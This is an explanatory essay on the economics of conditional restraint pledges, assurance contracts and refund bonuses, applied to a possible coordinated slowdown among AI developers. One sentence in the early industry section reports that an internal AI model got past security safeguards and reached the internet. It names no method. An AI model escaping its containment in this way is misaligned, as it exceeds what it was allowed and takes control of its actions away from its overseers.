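# Conditional restraint pledges, assurance contracts and minimum-participation clauses

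## Why restraint gets harder with more players, and what a conditional promise changes

Restraint means holding back from an action that benefits the actor but harms or endangers the group, such as racing, polluting or testing weapons. In theory, it tends to fail as the number of actors rises. One of the older proposals for preventing this is the conditional restraint pledge, which binds whoever makes it only once enough others have joined. Governments use such pledges in treaties that bind no state until a stated number have ratified them, and some AI developers have made promises whose force depends on what their rivals do.

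The AI industry provided a clear example in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary (Fortune, 2026). According to the full text, reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". On 12 September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The DeepMind chair, Demis Hassabis, had said "I think so" at Davos in January when asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big companies were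 willing (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

Several developers would each slow down if the rest did. Any of them could in theory slow down at any time, but their proposals depend on mutual action (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). They have taken only small steps alone. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got past security safeguards and reached the internet, Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January, and both companies acknowledge the competitive disadvantage. Amodei called even a six-week delay substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

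Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the usual name for the situation, a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do. That model may be too pessimistic. A developer that thought its own restraint would avert a catastrophe would have reason to hold back, since the catastrophe would harm it too, though it would much prefer that others held back instead. Game theorists call this n-person chicken, a game in which some players must yield to avoid disaster and each wants the others to do it. Many conflicts over public goods work this way, according to *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict*, although researchers usually model them as prisoner's dilemmas.

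### When one volunteer is enough

The simplest version is the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced. Each of n players decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to volunteer, which means giving up c. If at least one does, every player receives a benefit b, which is larger than c. If nobody does, they all receive nothing. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), Diekmann stressed that no player has a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best whatever the others do. A player does better by volunteering if nobody else will, and by not volunteering if somebody else will.

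The game has n stable outcomes in which exactly one player volunteers and the rest rely on that player. Diekmann (1993) noted that players can seldom reach these outcomes without some way of settling whose turn it is. If they have no way to settle this, the natural prediction is the mixed equilibrium, in which each player volunteers with some probability and no player gains by changing their own probability.

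Finding that probability takes two steps. A volunteer is sure of b − c. A player who sits still gets b unless all n − 1 others sit still too. If q is the chance that any one player sits still, the two choices are equally good when c = b × q^(n−1), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n players sit still is q^n, which gives Diekmann's result:

chance that nobody volunteers = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

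Each player has to be just worried enough that the others won't act to be willing to make the sacrifice. The chance that everyone else fails to act must therefore equal c/b, however many others there are. With more players, it stays at c/b only if each player is less likely to act. The group as a whole fails only if the remaining player also fails to act, which becomes more likely as n grows. The figures below assume that the sacrifice is half as large as the benefit to each player (c/b = 0.5).

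| Players | Chance that a given player volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 49.7% |

The group-size effect is the fall in the chance that enough actors hold back as the number of actors rises. Most of the fall happens between two players and five, and the chance of failure never exceeds c/b. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) found the same levelling off in a model of bystanders deciding whether to rescue an injured person. The c/b limit keeps failure rare when disaster is much worse than the sacrifice. If it is a hundred times worse, the chance of failure rises sixtyfold between two players and ten, but only from 0.01% to about 0.6%.

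*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) models a group that picks only one of its volunteers to act, so no effort is duplicated. Even then, the chance that nobody volunteers grows with the size of the group. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) surveys the experiments, which confirm that individuals volunteer less in larger groups but typically do not find that larger groups fail more often. People in large groups evidently volunteer more than the equilibrium predicts, so it is doubtful that the model's group-size effect holds for real groups when one volunteer is enough.

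### One, some or all

Restraint by a single player is rarely enough. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) describes a more general game, in which at least k players must make a sacrifice for the group to succeed, and those who make it lose c whether or not the group succeeds. When k is 1, any volunteer guarantees success, but when k is 2 or more, a player can make the sacrifice and still suffer the disaster because too few others did the same.

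It also means that holding back gains a player b only when that player is pivotal, meaning that exactly k − 1 others hold back. Take ten players, five of whom must hold back. If all of them hold back with the same probability, the chance that any one is pivotal peaks at about 26%. With c/b at 0.5, that chance is too low to justify holding back, so the only equilibrium in which all players behave alike is the one where nobody holds back. Outcomes with exactly five restrained players are still stable, but someone has to arrange which five. With three players and two needed, each can be pivotal half the time, and some restraint survives.

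If all must hold back for restraint to succeed, each actor's choice decides the outcome whenever the others comply, and a group whose members trust one another has no reason to fail. But larger groups are less reliable. If each actor independently holds back with 90% probability, two actors both do so 81% of the time, while ten all do so only 35% of the time.

Real cases fit these types roughly. One actor is enough when a company pays to develop a safety technique and then publishes it for the rest to copy. Reducing atmospheric pollution requires some of the actors, because emissions add up and a large enough group of big emitters can achieve most of the reduction while others carry on. There is no sharp threshold for success. A ban on nuclear tests comes close to requiring all, at least among the states able to test, because one state's tests give its rivals a military reason to resume their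 own.

An AI race looks most like the test ban. If a single uncontrolled system could do the damage, every developer able to build one has to hold back. Developers far behind cannot build one yet, so how many must join depends on how long the slowdown lasts. By Amodei's figures, as ABC News reported them, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Chinese developers would therefore have to join a two-year slowdown but not a six-week one. Amodei likewise warned in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. The plan in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accordingly adds participants in stages: Anthropic gives outside evaluators employee-like access on its own, companies in democratic countries coordinate on limits to the rate of progress, and governments then try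 to bring in authoritarian states.

### Fear of being alone, and the wish to let others pay

An actor may refuse to hold back for either of two reasons, which look the same from outside. It may fear that it would be the only one to hold back and would achieve nothing. Or it may expect enough others to hold back and want to benefit without doing so itself. The economist Alexander Tabarrok separated the two motives with an example about a flood in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998). A town must build a dike six feet high, and work on anything lower is wasted. The table gives one resident's payoffs with no agreement and under each of two announcements by the mayor.

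| Rule | If the others stay home: resident stays home / helps | If the others help: resident stays home / helps |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 / −100 | 950 / 900 |
| Work starts only if enough people sign up | 0 / 0 | 950 / 900 |
| Work starts only if everyone signs up | 0 / 0 | 0 / 900 |

In the first row the resident does better at home in both columns, but for different reasons. In the left column he would lose 100 by acting alone, while in the right column he gains an extra 50 by free-riding. Tabarrok, who traces the distinction to Sen in 1967 and Schmidtz in 1991, imagines a town of people who would never knowingly free-ride but don't know this about each other. Each still stays home if he expects the others to, and the town then floods even though nobody is free-riding. *The Free Rider Problem* similarly notes that the term "free-riding" doesn't apply when a group fails to produce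 a good at all, because there is no good to benefit from.

The mayor's first announcement is a conditional promise, and it wipes out the loss of 100. Nobody who signs can end up working alone. The 50 is untouched, so a purely selfish resident who expects enough signatures without his own will keep his in his pocket. Only the second announcement removes that temptation, by making every resident pivotal: whoever stays home now gets the flood. The conditional promise thus deals with fear directly, and with free-riding only where the signer believes that the outcome turns on its own signature. (Universal refusal remains an equilibrium even under the second announcement, because a resident who expects the others to refuse gains nothing by signing. Tabarrok's own remedy is to pay the signers if the contract fails.)

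A conditional promise helps much more in some games than in others. Where one volunteer is enough, as in Diekmann's game, nobody risks acting in vain, so the only problem is free-riding and the promise has no fear to remove. Where everyone must hold back, the fear of acting in vain is nearly the whole problem, and the promise addresses it directly. Between these extremes, whoever drafts the promise can choose the threshold (k of n), the number of actors who must join before it binds. A higher threshold makes each signer more likely to be pivotal once the others have joined, but it also makes it easier for one refusal to keep the promise from taking effect.

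A unanimity rule also has to be believable. *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, a review of David Schmidtz's book *The Limits of Government*, considers a dike project whose organiser offers a new contract after a failed first round, leaving out those who refused. Some of them will be what Schmidtz calls honest holdouts, people who did not want the project at that price. But a free rider can pose as one, refuse in the first round, and benefit from the dike that the others build in the second. The rule makes people pivotal only if they believe there will be no second round, or that waiting for one will leave them worse off than signing. This is a problem for restraint agreements among states or companies, which can usually reopen talks.

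What a conditional promise could do depends a good deal on whether AI developers are kept from slowing down by fear of doing so alone or by hope of free-riding, and the evidence on this is thin. The July statement and Hassabis's answer at Davos both point to fear, but a developer that privately hoped to free-ride would say the same. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, viewed the September endorsements with roughly this suspicion, as Berkowitz reported, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. A binding conditional offer would be a fairer test than Sacks's dare, because a developer that fears only being alone can refuse in good faith to slow down by itself, but has little reason to refuse a promise that binds it only if its rivals join.

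### Three forms of the remedy

Economists developed the idea through work on public goods. Brubaker's *Free Ride, Free Revelation, or Golden Rule?* (1975) is an early source. Schmidtz worked the idea out in 1991 with the example of a fund for AIDS research, whose contract would be enforceable against a contributor only if the rest of the group had pledged enough to make the project worth that contributor's money. This is an assurance contract, a promise that binds its signers only if a stated number of others also sign. Similar arrangements include the conditional money-back guarantees of daily-deal websites such as Groupon, which Lee's *Gaining Assurances* (2012) groups with federal deposit insurance. According to Lee, such guarantees work by changing what people stand to lose, whereas the traditional approach tried to change what they expect of each other.

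Treaties use a minimum-participation clause, under which no party is bound until a stated number, share or list of states has ratified. The logic is the same, but each state chooses when to ratify and can see how many others already have.

AI developers have produced a looser form, the competitor-contingent commitment, a promise whose force depends on what rival developers do or how far ahead they are. OpenAI's Charter contains one, in a clause about ceasing to compete with another project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A company can make such a promise alone, and whether it applies can depend on a judgement about rivals rather than a count of signatories.

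Conditional restraint pledges, assurance contracts and minimum-participation clauses all aim to reduce the fear of acting alone. They differ in how often one signer's decision determines whether the condition is met, and in who decides that it has been met. A threshold that works among five companies may work badly among fifty, because each company then has more reason to think that the others will reach it without its help, or that someone will prevent them from reaching it. How much of the added difficulty of restraint in larger groups does each form remove?

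## How a signing threshold changes the decision to hold back

Suppose n players each decide, without knowing what the others will do, whether to sign a promise to hold back. If at least k sign, the promise binds. Every signer then gives up c, and each player receives a benefit b, larger than c, whether or not they signed. If fewer than k sign, nobody has to hold back and nobody gains anything.

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, compared this game with one in which contributors lose c even if too few others contribute. In their version, players make fixed contributions to a shared good, so the protection is a refund. Restraint can't be refunded in this way, because a company that halts a project while it waits for its rivals to sign does not get the lost months back. The protection is complete only if nobody has to start holding back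 until enough players have signed.

### What one signature can change

Take the position of a single player, and let X be the number of other players who sign.

| Other signers (X) | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than k − 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly k − 1 | b − c | 0 |
| k or more | b − c | b |

If fewer than k − 1 others sign, the player's choice makes no difference because the promise fails either way. If exactly k − 1 others sign, the player is pivotal and gains b − c by signing. If k or more others sign, the player gets the benefit anyway and loses c by signing. Without the threshold clause, a player who held back in the first case would lose c. The clause removes that loss and leaves the other two cases unchanged.

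In a mixed equilibrium, the expected gain from signing must equal the expected loss:

(b − c) × P(X = k − 1) = c × P(X ≥ k)

Adding c × P(X = k − 1) to both sides gives a neater form:

b × P(X = k − 1) = c × P(X ≥ k − 1)

In the game without the clause, the corresponding condition is b × P(X = k − 1) = c. The left-hand sides are the same because a pivotal player brings about the same benefit in both games. The right-hand sides differ because a player who holds back without the clause always loses c, while a signer loses c only if at least k − 1 others also sign.

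Dividing the signing condition through gives P(X = k − 1) / P(X ≥ k − 1) = c/b. The left side is the probability, given that the promise ends up binding, that it would have failed without this player's signature. Signing is worthwhile when that probability is above c/b. The player can ignore cases where the promise fails, because signing then commits the player to nothing.

A small example shows how to calculate the chance of success from this condition. Suppose three of four players must sign, and the sacrifice is half the benefit (c/b = 0.5). If each of the other three signs with probability p, the chance that exactly two sign is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance that all three sign is p³. Because c/b = 0.5, the fourth player is indifferent when these chances are equal, which happens at p = 3/4. If all four sign with this probability, the chance that at least three sign is 4 × (3/4)³ × (1/4) +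 (3/4)⁴, or about 0.74.

### Larger groups

The table gives the chance of success for the same sacrifice at three group sizes. The number before each slash is for the signing game, and the number after it is for the game without the clause, in the best equilibrium where all players behave alike.

| Threshold | 2 players | 4 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player (k = 1) | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
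| Half the players (k = n/2) | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.60 / 0 | 0.34 / 0 |
| All but one (k = n − 1) | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0 | 0.74 / 0 |

With two players, all three thresholds equal one signature, so the rows start from the same figure. When one volunteer is enough, the clause changes nothing, and the figures are the same as in the volunteer's dilemma.

At the higher thresholds, the clause raises the chance of success from zero to between a third and three quarters. Without it, nobody holds back in any of the four cells that end in zero, because a player is pivotal at most 44% of the time, which is too seldom to justify a certain sacrifice worth half the benefit.

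The second row nevertheless falls quickly. With a hundred players and a threshold of fifty, the chance of success is below 0.1%. Players must sign with a probability below one half, because otherwise a large group would usually pass the threshold with signatures to spare and hardly anyone would be pivotal. As the group grows, that probability approaches one third in this example and the share who actually sign varies less around its average, so a group that needs half its members reliably gets only about a third.

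A threshold of all but one avoids this. A player gains by refusing only if every other player signs. In equilibrium, each of n players signs with probability (n − 1)/n, so on average one player refuses, whatever the group's size. The chance that no more than one refuses stays near 74% even with a hundred players. Allowing more refusals lowers the chance of success. In a large group, it is about 49% if the threshold allows two refusals and 33% if it allows three.

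If all must sign (k = n), signing is weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than refusing and is sometimes better. A player who signs gains b − c if everyone else signs too, and otherwise loses nothing. Everyone can also hold back in equilibrium without the clause, but only if they trust each other a great deal. With ten players and c/b at 0.5, holding back without the clause is worthwhile only if each of the other nine does so with a probability of at least 93%, whereas signing with the clause is worthwhile if there is any chance that all the others will sign.

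Setting the threshold above the number of players whose restraint is necessary can therefore raise each player's expected payoff. Suppose that restraint by five players out of ten would be enough. With the threshold at five, each player can expect a payoff of about a quarter of b. At nine it is 39% of b, and at ten, if all sign, it is half of b, even though more players hold back. The comparison assumes that the players believe the threshold will be applied, and so expect that eight willing signers will not hold back if the ninth refuses.

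### When the number required stays fixed

The group might instead need a fixed number of contributors, however many people benefit. A town that needs two volunteers to repair a pump still needs two after its population doubles. With the clause in place and c/b at 0.5, the chance of getting two signatures is 74% among three players and 43% among ten, and it levels off at about 36% as the group grows further.

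The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups are less likely to obtain any amount of a shared good. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, proved a version of this for the game without refunds. With the threshold fixed at any number above one, each additional player lowers both the chance of success and every member's payoff in the best equilibrium where all players behave alike. If the sacrifice is large enough, nobody contributes once the group exceeds a critical size. When six contributors are needed and each gives up something worth a fifth of the benefit, that size is 22.

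Refunds remove the critical size, because Palfrey and Rosenthal's game with refunds has an equilibrium in which some players contribute whenever the sacrifice c is less than the benefit b. Nöldeke and Peña proved that the chance of success still falls with each extra player for sacrifices up to a limit, which is about 37% of the benefit for a threshold of two and lower for higher thresholds. It is not known whether the chance always falls for larger sacrifices, though it does in the pump example, where the sacrifice is half the benefit.

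Palfrey and Rosenthal remarked that mixed equilibria "disappear" as the number of players grows. With a fixed threshold and no refunds, each player's chance of contributing shrinks toward zero, but if the sacrifice is small enough, the group's chance of success does not, because there are more players who might contribute.

Most cases of restraint are less favourable than the pump. A new donor to a fixed project adds help, but a new polluter or AI developer adds harm and usually raises the number of actors who must hold back. The table rows in which the threshold rises with group size are therefore the better guide. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) reached a related conclusion for groups whose members have private information. As such a group grows very large, its chance of success under the best rules it could adopt tends to either one or zero, depending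 on how fast the *fraction* of members it needs falls.

### When restraint is cheap

The clause makes less difference to the best outcome when the sacrifice is small. Suppose the group succeeds if at least five of its ten players hold back, and each player who does so sacrifices a fifth of the benefit. Without the clause, each player holds back with a probability of about 57% in the better mixed equilibrium, and the group succeeds 77% of the time. With the clause, the probability of holding back rises to 59% and the success rate to 82%. If the sacrifice is one hundredth of the benefit, the group succeeds more than 99% of the time with or without the clause. Players who hold back then lose little if too few others do, so protecting them from that loss changes little.

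In these cases the clause also removes a tipping point, an effect that is not visible from the best outcome alone. In the example with a sacrifice of a fifth, if players without the clause expect each other to hold back less than about 33% of the time, each is too rarely pivotal for holding back to be worthwhile, and restraint collapses. In the signing game, when the others are unlikely to sign, an extra signature is almost never superfluous, so even a slight chance of reaching the threshold is a reason to sign. Signing can therefore increase even in a group that starts out pessimistic.

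If AI developers believe that the danger is very large compared with what they would lose by delaying, a conditional promise to slow down would add a lot when each of them privately favours slowing down but wrongly thinks the others do not. It would add little if they already expected restraint from each other.

### Empty lists, half-filled lists and named signers

The equilibria discussed so far are those in which all players behave alike and some of them sign. If k is two or more, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to sign, as in Tabarrok's dike example. The clause makes this outcome fragile, because a lone signer loses nothing, but doesn't rule it out. For example, if five signatures are required from ten players, c/b is 0.5 and each of the other players has a 10% chance of signing, a signature is worth only about 0.3% of the benefit, so even a small inconvenience would outweigh it.

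A partly filled list is also an equilibrium if it is at least two names short. No single player can complete it, and those who have signed have no reason to withdraw because of the refund. Without a refund, they would withdraw to save c. This is why Palfrey and Rosenthal found that the refund game has every equilibrium in pure strategies (those in which nobody randomises) that the game without refunds has, and can have more. In all the additional equilibria, too few players sign. A treaty or pledge can therefore collect signatures for years without ever taking effect, even though everyone on the list is behaving rationally.

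The outcome is most efficient when exactly k players sign. Each signer is pivotal and would lose b − c by leaving, and no outsider gains by joining. Success is certain at any group size, and no sacrifice is wasted. With five signers out of ten players and c/b at 0.5, the average payoff is three quarters of b, three times the expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium with the same threshold.

There are 252 ways to choose five players out of ten, and each player prefers the ones that leave it out. The mixed equilibrium assumes that the players have no way to settle on one, but Nöldeke and Peña point out that this assumption fails if they deal with each other repeatedly, since they can then base their choices on what each did before. A handful of AI companies know each other well and could, in principle, agree on who does what. Such an agreement helps only if the group can excuse some of them,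 and it can't if every leading developer has to hold back.

### Contributions of any size

Free-riding is attractive partly because signing is all or nothing. If six players sign when five would be enough, any one of them could have stayed out without harm. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, asked what happens if people can contribute any amount. In their example, a group of neighbours may buy a streetlight, and everyone knows its cost and how much it is worth to each neighbour. Each neighbour gives a sum to a collector, who buys the light if the total covers the cost and otherwise returns all the money.

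They proved that if the light is worth more to the neighbours than it costs, they will get it. In every equilibrium that passes two tests of plausibility, the contributions add up to exactly the cost, and nobody pays more than the light is worth to them. Every contributor is therefore pivotal, because the neighbours would lose the light if any one of them took back a single dollar. The result holds for any number of neighbours.

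The two tests matter because the game also has equilibria in which nobody gets a light. Suppose the light costs 1 and each of two neighbours values it at 0.6. If both give nothing, neither can gain by changing alone, because that would mean paying 1 for something worth 0.6. Bagnoli and Lipman rule out this outcome by first discarding dominated strategies, meaning choices that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Offering more than 0.6 is one of these. Each neighbour can then be sure that the other will not offer more than 0.6, so an offer below 0.4 can never be enough. Raising such an offer costs nothing if the light still isn't funded, and might secure it. The second test requires each choice to remain a best one even if the others have a small chance of making mistakes, and equilibria without the light do not pass it.

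In a comparable agreement on restraint, each actor would name its own emissions cut or length of delay, and all the offers would lapse unless the total reached a target. In theory such an agreement could succeed at any group size. But the theorem assumes that the benefit is all or nothing and that everyone knows what restraint is worth to everyone else, which rival states and companies have reasons to conceal.

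A second streetlight shows why that matters. Suppose two neighbours each value the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7, and one light costs 1 while two cost 2.3. Two lights are worth buying, since the second adds 1.4 in value and 1.3 in cost. But if the collector buys as many lights as the money covers, at least one neighbour must pay 1 or more for them to get two. That neighbour can take back 1, lose only the second light, and come out 0.3 ahead. Bagnoli and Lipman explain that contributions hold up only if a small cut in what one person gives causes a large drop in what everybody gets.

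Many kinds of restraint, including pollution control, have no natural threshold below which the benefit disappears. The drafters of an agreement can write one in, but it works only if the parties would give up the smaller benefit when the total falls short. Bagnoli and Lipman's solution is to collect in rounds, for one light at a time, and stop for good at the first round that falls short. Each round then has its own threshold. They needed a more demanding notion of equilibrium to show that this works, so the case for it is weaker than the case for a single light.

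### The cost of taking part

Under a unanimity rule, signing is only weakly dominant, so a player who expects someone to refuse will not sign if doing so is even slightly costly. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, used costs of this kind to argue more generally against the proposition that people who can enforce voluntary agreements at no cost will reach efficient outcomes. In a truly voluntary agreement, they argued, each person first decides whether to take part, and then only the participants bargain with each other. In their model of a public good, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium.

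In the signing game, such costs bring back the group-size effect. Suppose all n players must sign, c is half of b, and signing costs 1% of b whether or not the promise binds. The cost could come from legal work or from disclosing plans a player would rather keep private. Signing is now worthwhile only if the chance that *all* the others sign is at least 2%. With two players, the other player therefore needs to sign with a probability of only 2%. For the same signing cost, each of the others must sign with a probability of at least 65% in a group of ten, and 96% in a group of a hundred.

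Later work also found that outcomes differ between two players and larger groups. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen conclude that contract negotiations between two players lead to efficient outcomes whether or not participation is compulsory. With more than two players and voluntary participation, in some situations every equilibrium that meets their consistency requirement is inefficient. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) found that inefficiency can persist even for club goods, from which a group can exclude people who do not pay. Some players do better by staying away while the others provide the good, and then negotiating for access. A holdout from a restraint agreement can likewise wait until the others have committed and then negotiate terms for joining.

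Dixit and Olson concluded that some coercion may be necessary, and outlined a form of it that restores efficiency. This is difficult to apply to restraint agreements, since states and companies often turn to conditional promises because nobody can coerce them. The more practical lesson is to keep the burden of signing low, and to require inspections and disclosures only once the promise binds. However, if signing carries no burden, the other players learn little from a signature about whether the signer means to comply.

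### Refunds and named contributors in the laboratory

Experiments have tested both solutions, the refund and the named group. In van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes's *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (1983), members of small groups could each give a fixed sum, and all of them benefited if enough people gave. Groups that could talk beforehand worked out how many contributors they needed and who these would be. They obtained the benefit every time, with almost no wasted contributions. Groups that could not talk did less well.

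So people who could talk to each other easily reached the outcome with exactly k signers, even though it looks hard to reach in theory. Anyone named as a contributor knew that the good depended on them. It is less clear how far this applies to larger groups, where conversation is harder, or to rivals who could lose much more than a small sum by being named.

Dawes, Orbell, Randy Simmons and colleagues then looked at why people fail to contribute. In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (1986), they compared a money-back guarantee, which addresses the fear of contributing in vain, with a rule that makes everybody pay once enough people have volunteered, which addresses free-riding. In their experiments, the compulsory rule raised contributions much more than the guarantee did.

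This is the most discouraging laboratory result for conditional promises, which offer the guarantee without forcing everyone to contribute. The theory suggests one reason: people who trust a guarantee expect it to bring in more contributors, which makes it seem more likely that the group can succeed without them. The guarantee can therefore strengthen the temptation to rely on others even as it removes the fear of contributing in vain.

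Several other experiments, including one by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker in 1989, have found that refunds do help. Refunds seem to help most when the threshold is high, because a high threshold discourages people from contributing if they stand to lose their money, but not if they will get it back. This agrees with the figures for the signing game.

In *No Refund, No Problem*, Jacobson and Spraggon (2025) combined a threshold with a good that grows with each contribution, and found that optional refunds did relatively poorly when people chose them after the event. A restraint pledge would have a similar weakness if it let signers decide, after narrowly missing the threshold, whether to hold back anyway, because restraint that falls just short of the target may still be worth having.

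The empty list is also a real danger. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) gave groups of ten people two minutes to fund a project that cost 300 experimental dollars. The project was worth between 20 and 100 to each person, and about 600 to an average group. Participants could pledge as often as they liked while watching the total grow, and they paid only if it reached 300.

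In the researchers' theory, early pledges should not affect the chance of success in this game, because a refundable pledge is not yet money spent, but in practice they made a large difference. Campaigns that started slowly usually missed the target by a wide margin, and people did not rescue them with late pledges. Cason and colleagues think that players took a slow start as a sign that others were free-riding, and stopped cooperating in return. When the researchers added payments to early contributors for campaigns that failed, the success rate rose by more than half. The rate with refunds alone must have been below two thirds, even though every project was worth more to its group than it cost.

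## Bonuses for signers, and the limit set by private information

An assurance contract protects its signers from loss, but it gives them no reason to sign a pledge that they expect to fail. In 1998, Tabarrok proposed a contract in which the organiser promises to pay each signer if too few others sign. Economists call this payment a refund bonus. They call the contract a dominant assurance contract because signing becomes a dominant strategy under a unanimity rule.

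### What the bonus changes

The organiser, whom Tabarrok calls the entrepreneur, offers N people a contract with a threshold K, a price S and a bonus F. If K or more people sign, each signer pays S and the entrepreneur produces a good worth V to each person, including those who refused. If fewer sign, nobody pays and each signer receives F. In a restraint pledge, signers hold back instead of paying, so the sacrifice c replaces S and the benefit b replaces V. Under a unanimity rule, one player's payoffs are as follows:

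| What the others do | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All of them sign | b − c | 0 |
| At least one refuses | F | 0 |

Signing is better in both rows. Without the bonus, the second row would be a tie at zero, so a pledge could fail even though everyone would gain from it. For a group of 25 people without a bonus, Tabarrok counted more than 33 million equilibria, and the group gets the good in only one of them. A bonus removes all the others, because anyone who refuses in them would do better to sign. The only equilibrium left is the one in which everyone signs.

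In Tabarrok's example in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), ten people each value a good at $100 and would each pay $80 for it. Someone who expects the other nine to sign gains $20 by signing too. Someone who expects a refusal also signs, because signers receive a bonus if the contract fails. Expecting others to refuse is therefore no longer a reason to refuse. If all ten sign in the hope of a bonus, the contract succeeds and nobody collects the bonus.

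This is why the entrepreneur never pays the bonus if all goes well, and why even a very small bonus is enough in theory. Tabarrok compares the bonus to deposit insurance in Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 model of bank runs, where a guarantee to repay depositors in full prevents the run that would have made the guarantee expensive. Signers have to believe the bonus would be paid, so Tabarrok assumes that they can enforce the contract.

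The bonus must exceed the cost of signing. If signing costs 1% of b, a bonus slightly above 1% of b makes signing worthwhile whatever the others do, whether there are ten players or a hundred.

### When not everyone has to sign

If K is less than N, signing is no longer dominant, because a player who expects K others to sign does better by staying out. Tabarrok showed that the bonus still removes every pure-strategy equilibrium in which the contract fails, provided the good is worth its price. In each remaining pure-strategy equilibrium exactly K people sign, but the bonus doesn't determine which K.

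Players with no way of settling it are left with the mixed equilibrium, which Tabarrok's paper sets aside. If X is again the number of other players who sign, the bonus adds one term to the condition for that equilibrium:

b × P(X = k − 1) + F × P(X < k − 1) = c × P(X ≥ k − 1)

The table gives the resulting chance of success when half the players must sign and the sacrifice is half the benefit.

| Bonus | 10 players | 100 players |
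|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | below 0.1% |
| A tenth of b | 45% | 24% |
| Half of b | 62% | 54% |

The improvement is greatest in the large group. As the number of players grows, the chance of being pivotal shrinks toward zero and the first term disappears. Players then weigh the bonus they would collect on failure against the sacrifice they would make on success. The chance of success levels off at F/(F + c), instead of falling to zero as it does without a bonus. This limit is 17% for the smaller bonus and 50% for the larger one.

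A bonus limits how far the pledge's chance of success falls as the group grows, but here the organiser does sometimes have to pay it. With a hundred players and a bonus of half of b, the pledge fails 46% of the time, and the organiser then owes the bonus to about 46 signers on average.

### Bonuses in the laboratory

*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reports the first experiment on the idea. Contributors chose how much to pledge, and the bonus was proportional to the pledge. In theory, such a campaign always succeeds and nobody collects a bonus, as long as the bonuses total no more than the net value of the good. If they totaled more, the group could gain more by narrowly failing than by succeeding. The experiment varied the bonus size, the group size and what participants knew about how much the others valued the good.

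Participants responded to the bonus as predicted, but with systematic deviations. These fitted quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Such errors partly restore the group-size effect even when signing is the dominant strategy. If each player makes the right choice 99% of the time, a unanimity pledge succeeds 90% of the time with ten players and 37% of the time with a hundred.

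In the crowdfunding experiment by Cason and colleagues, groups had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars. Each participant knew only their own value for a project, every round offered two projects at once, and nobody could withdraw a pledge. The bonus was 20% of a person's pledge. In one version it applied to all pledges, and in another only to those made in the first minute.

| | No bonus | Bonus at any time | Bonus in first minute only |
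|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall of failed projects | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Projects that came within one person's reach | 65% | 94% | 89% |

The last row shows how many projects reached a point where a single contributor would have profited from paying everything still missing. Nearly all projects with a bonus reached it, compared with two-thirds of those without one. Among the projects that reached it, the success rate was about the same with a bonus at any time (65%) as with none (67%), and somewhat higher with the early bonus (75%).

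The theory would predict that pattern. A bonus overcomes people's fear of backing a project that will fail, but once the project is close to its target, each person still wants others to pay the rest. Cason and colleagues describe this as a waiting game. When the bonus was available throughout, people delayed, then rushed to pledge in the final seconds, and some campaigns failed because those late pledges fell short. The success rate also fell by about one percentage point with each round, whether or not there was a bonus.

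Restricting the bonus to the first minute also made it cheaper. Based on the average pledges in failed campaigns, the organiser would have paid about 21 experimental dollars per campaign with the bonus available throughout, and about 13 with the early bonus. The project cost 300. A 10% bonus raised the success rate by less.

All these groups had ten members. Cason and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Diederich and others, which found that efficient funding can be as hard for a group of 10 as for one of 40 or 100. This gives some reason to think the results carry over to larger groups, though the experiment concerned public goods in general rather than bonuses.

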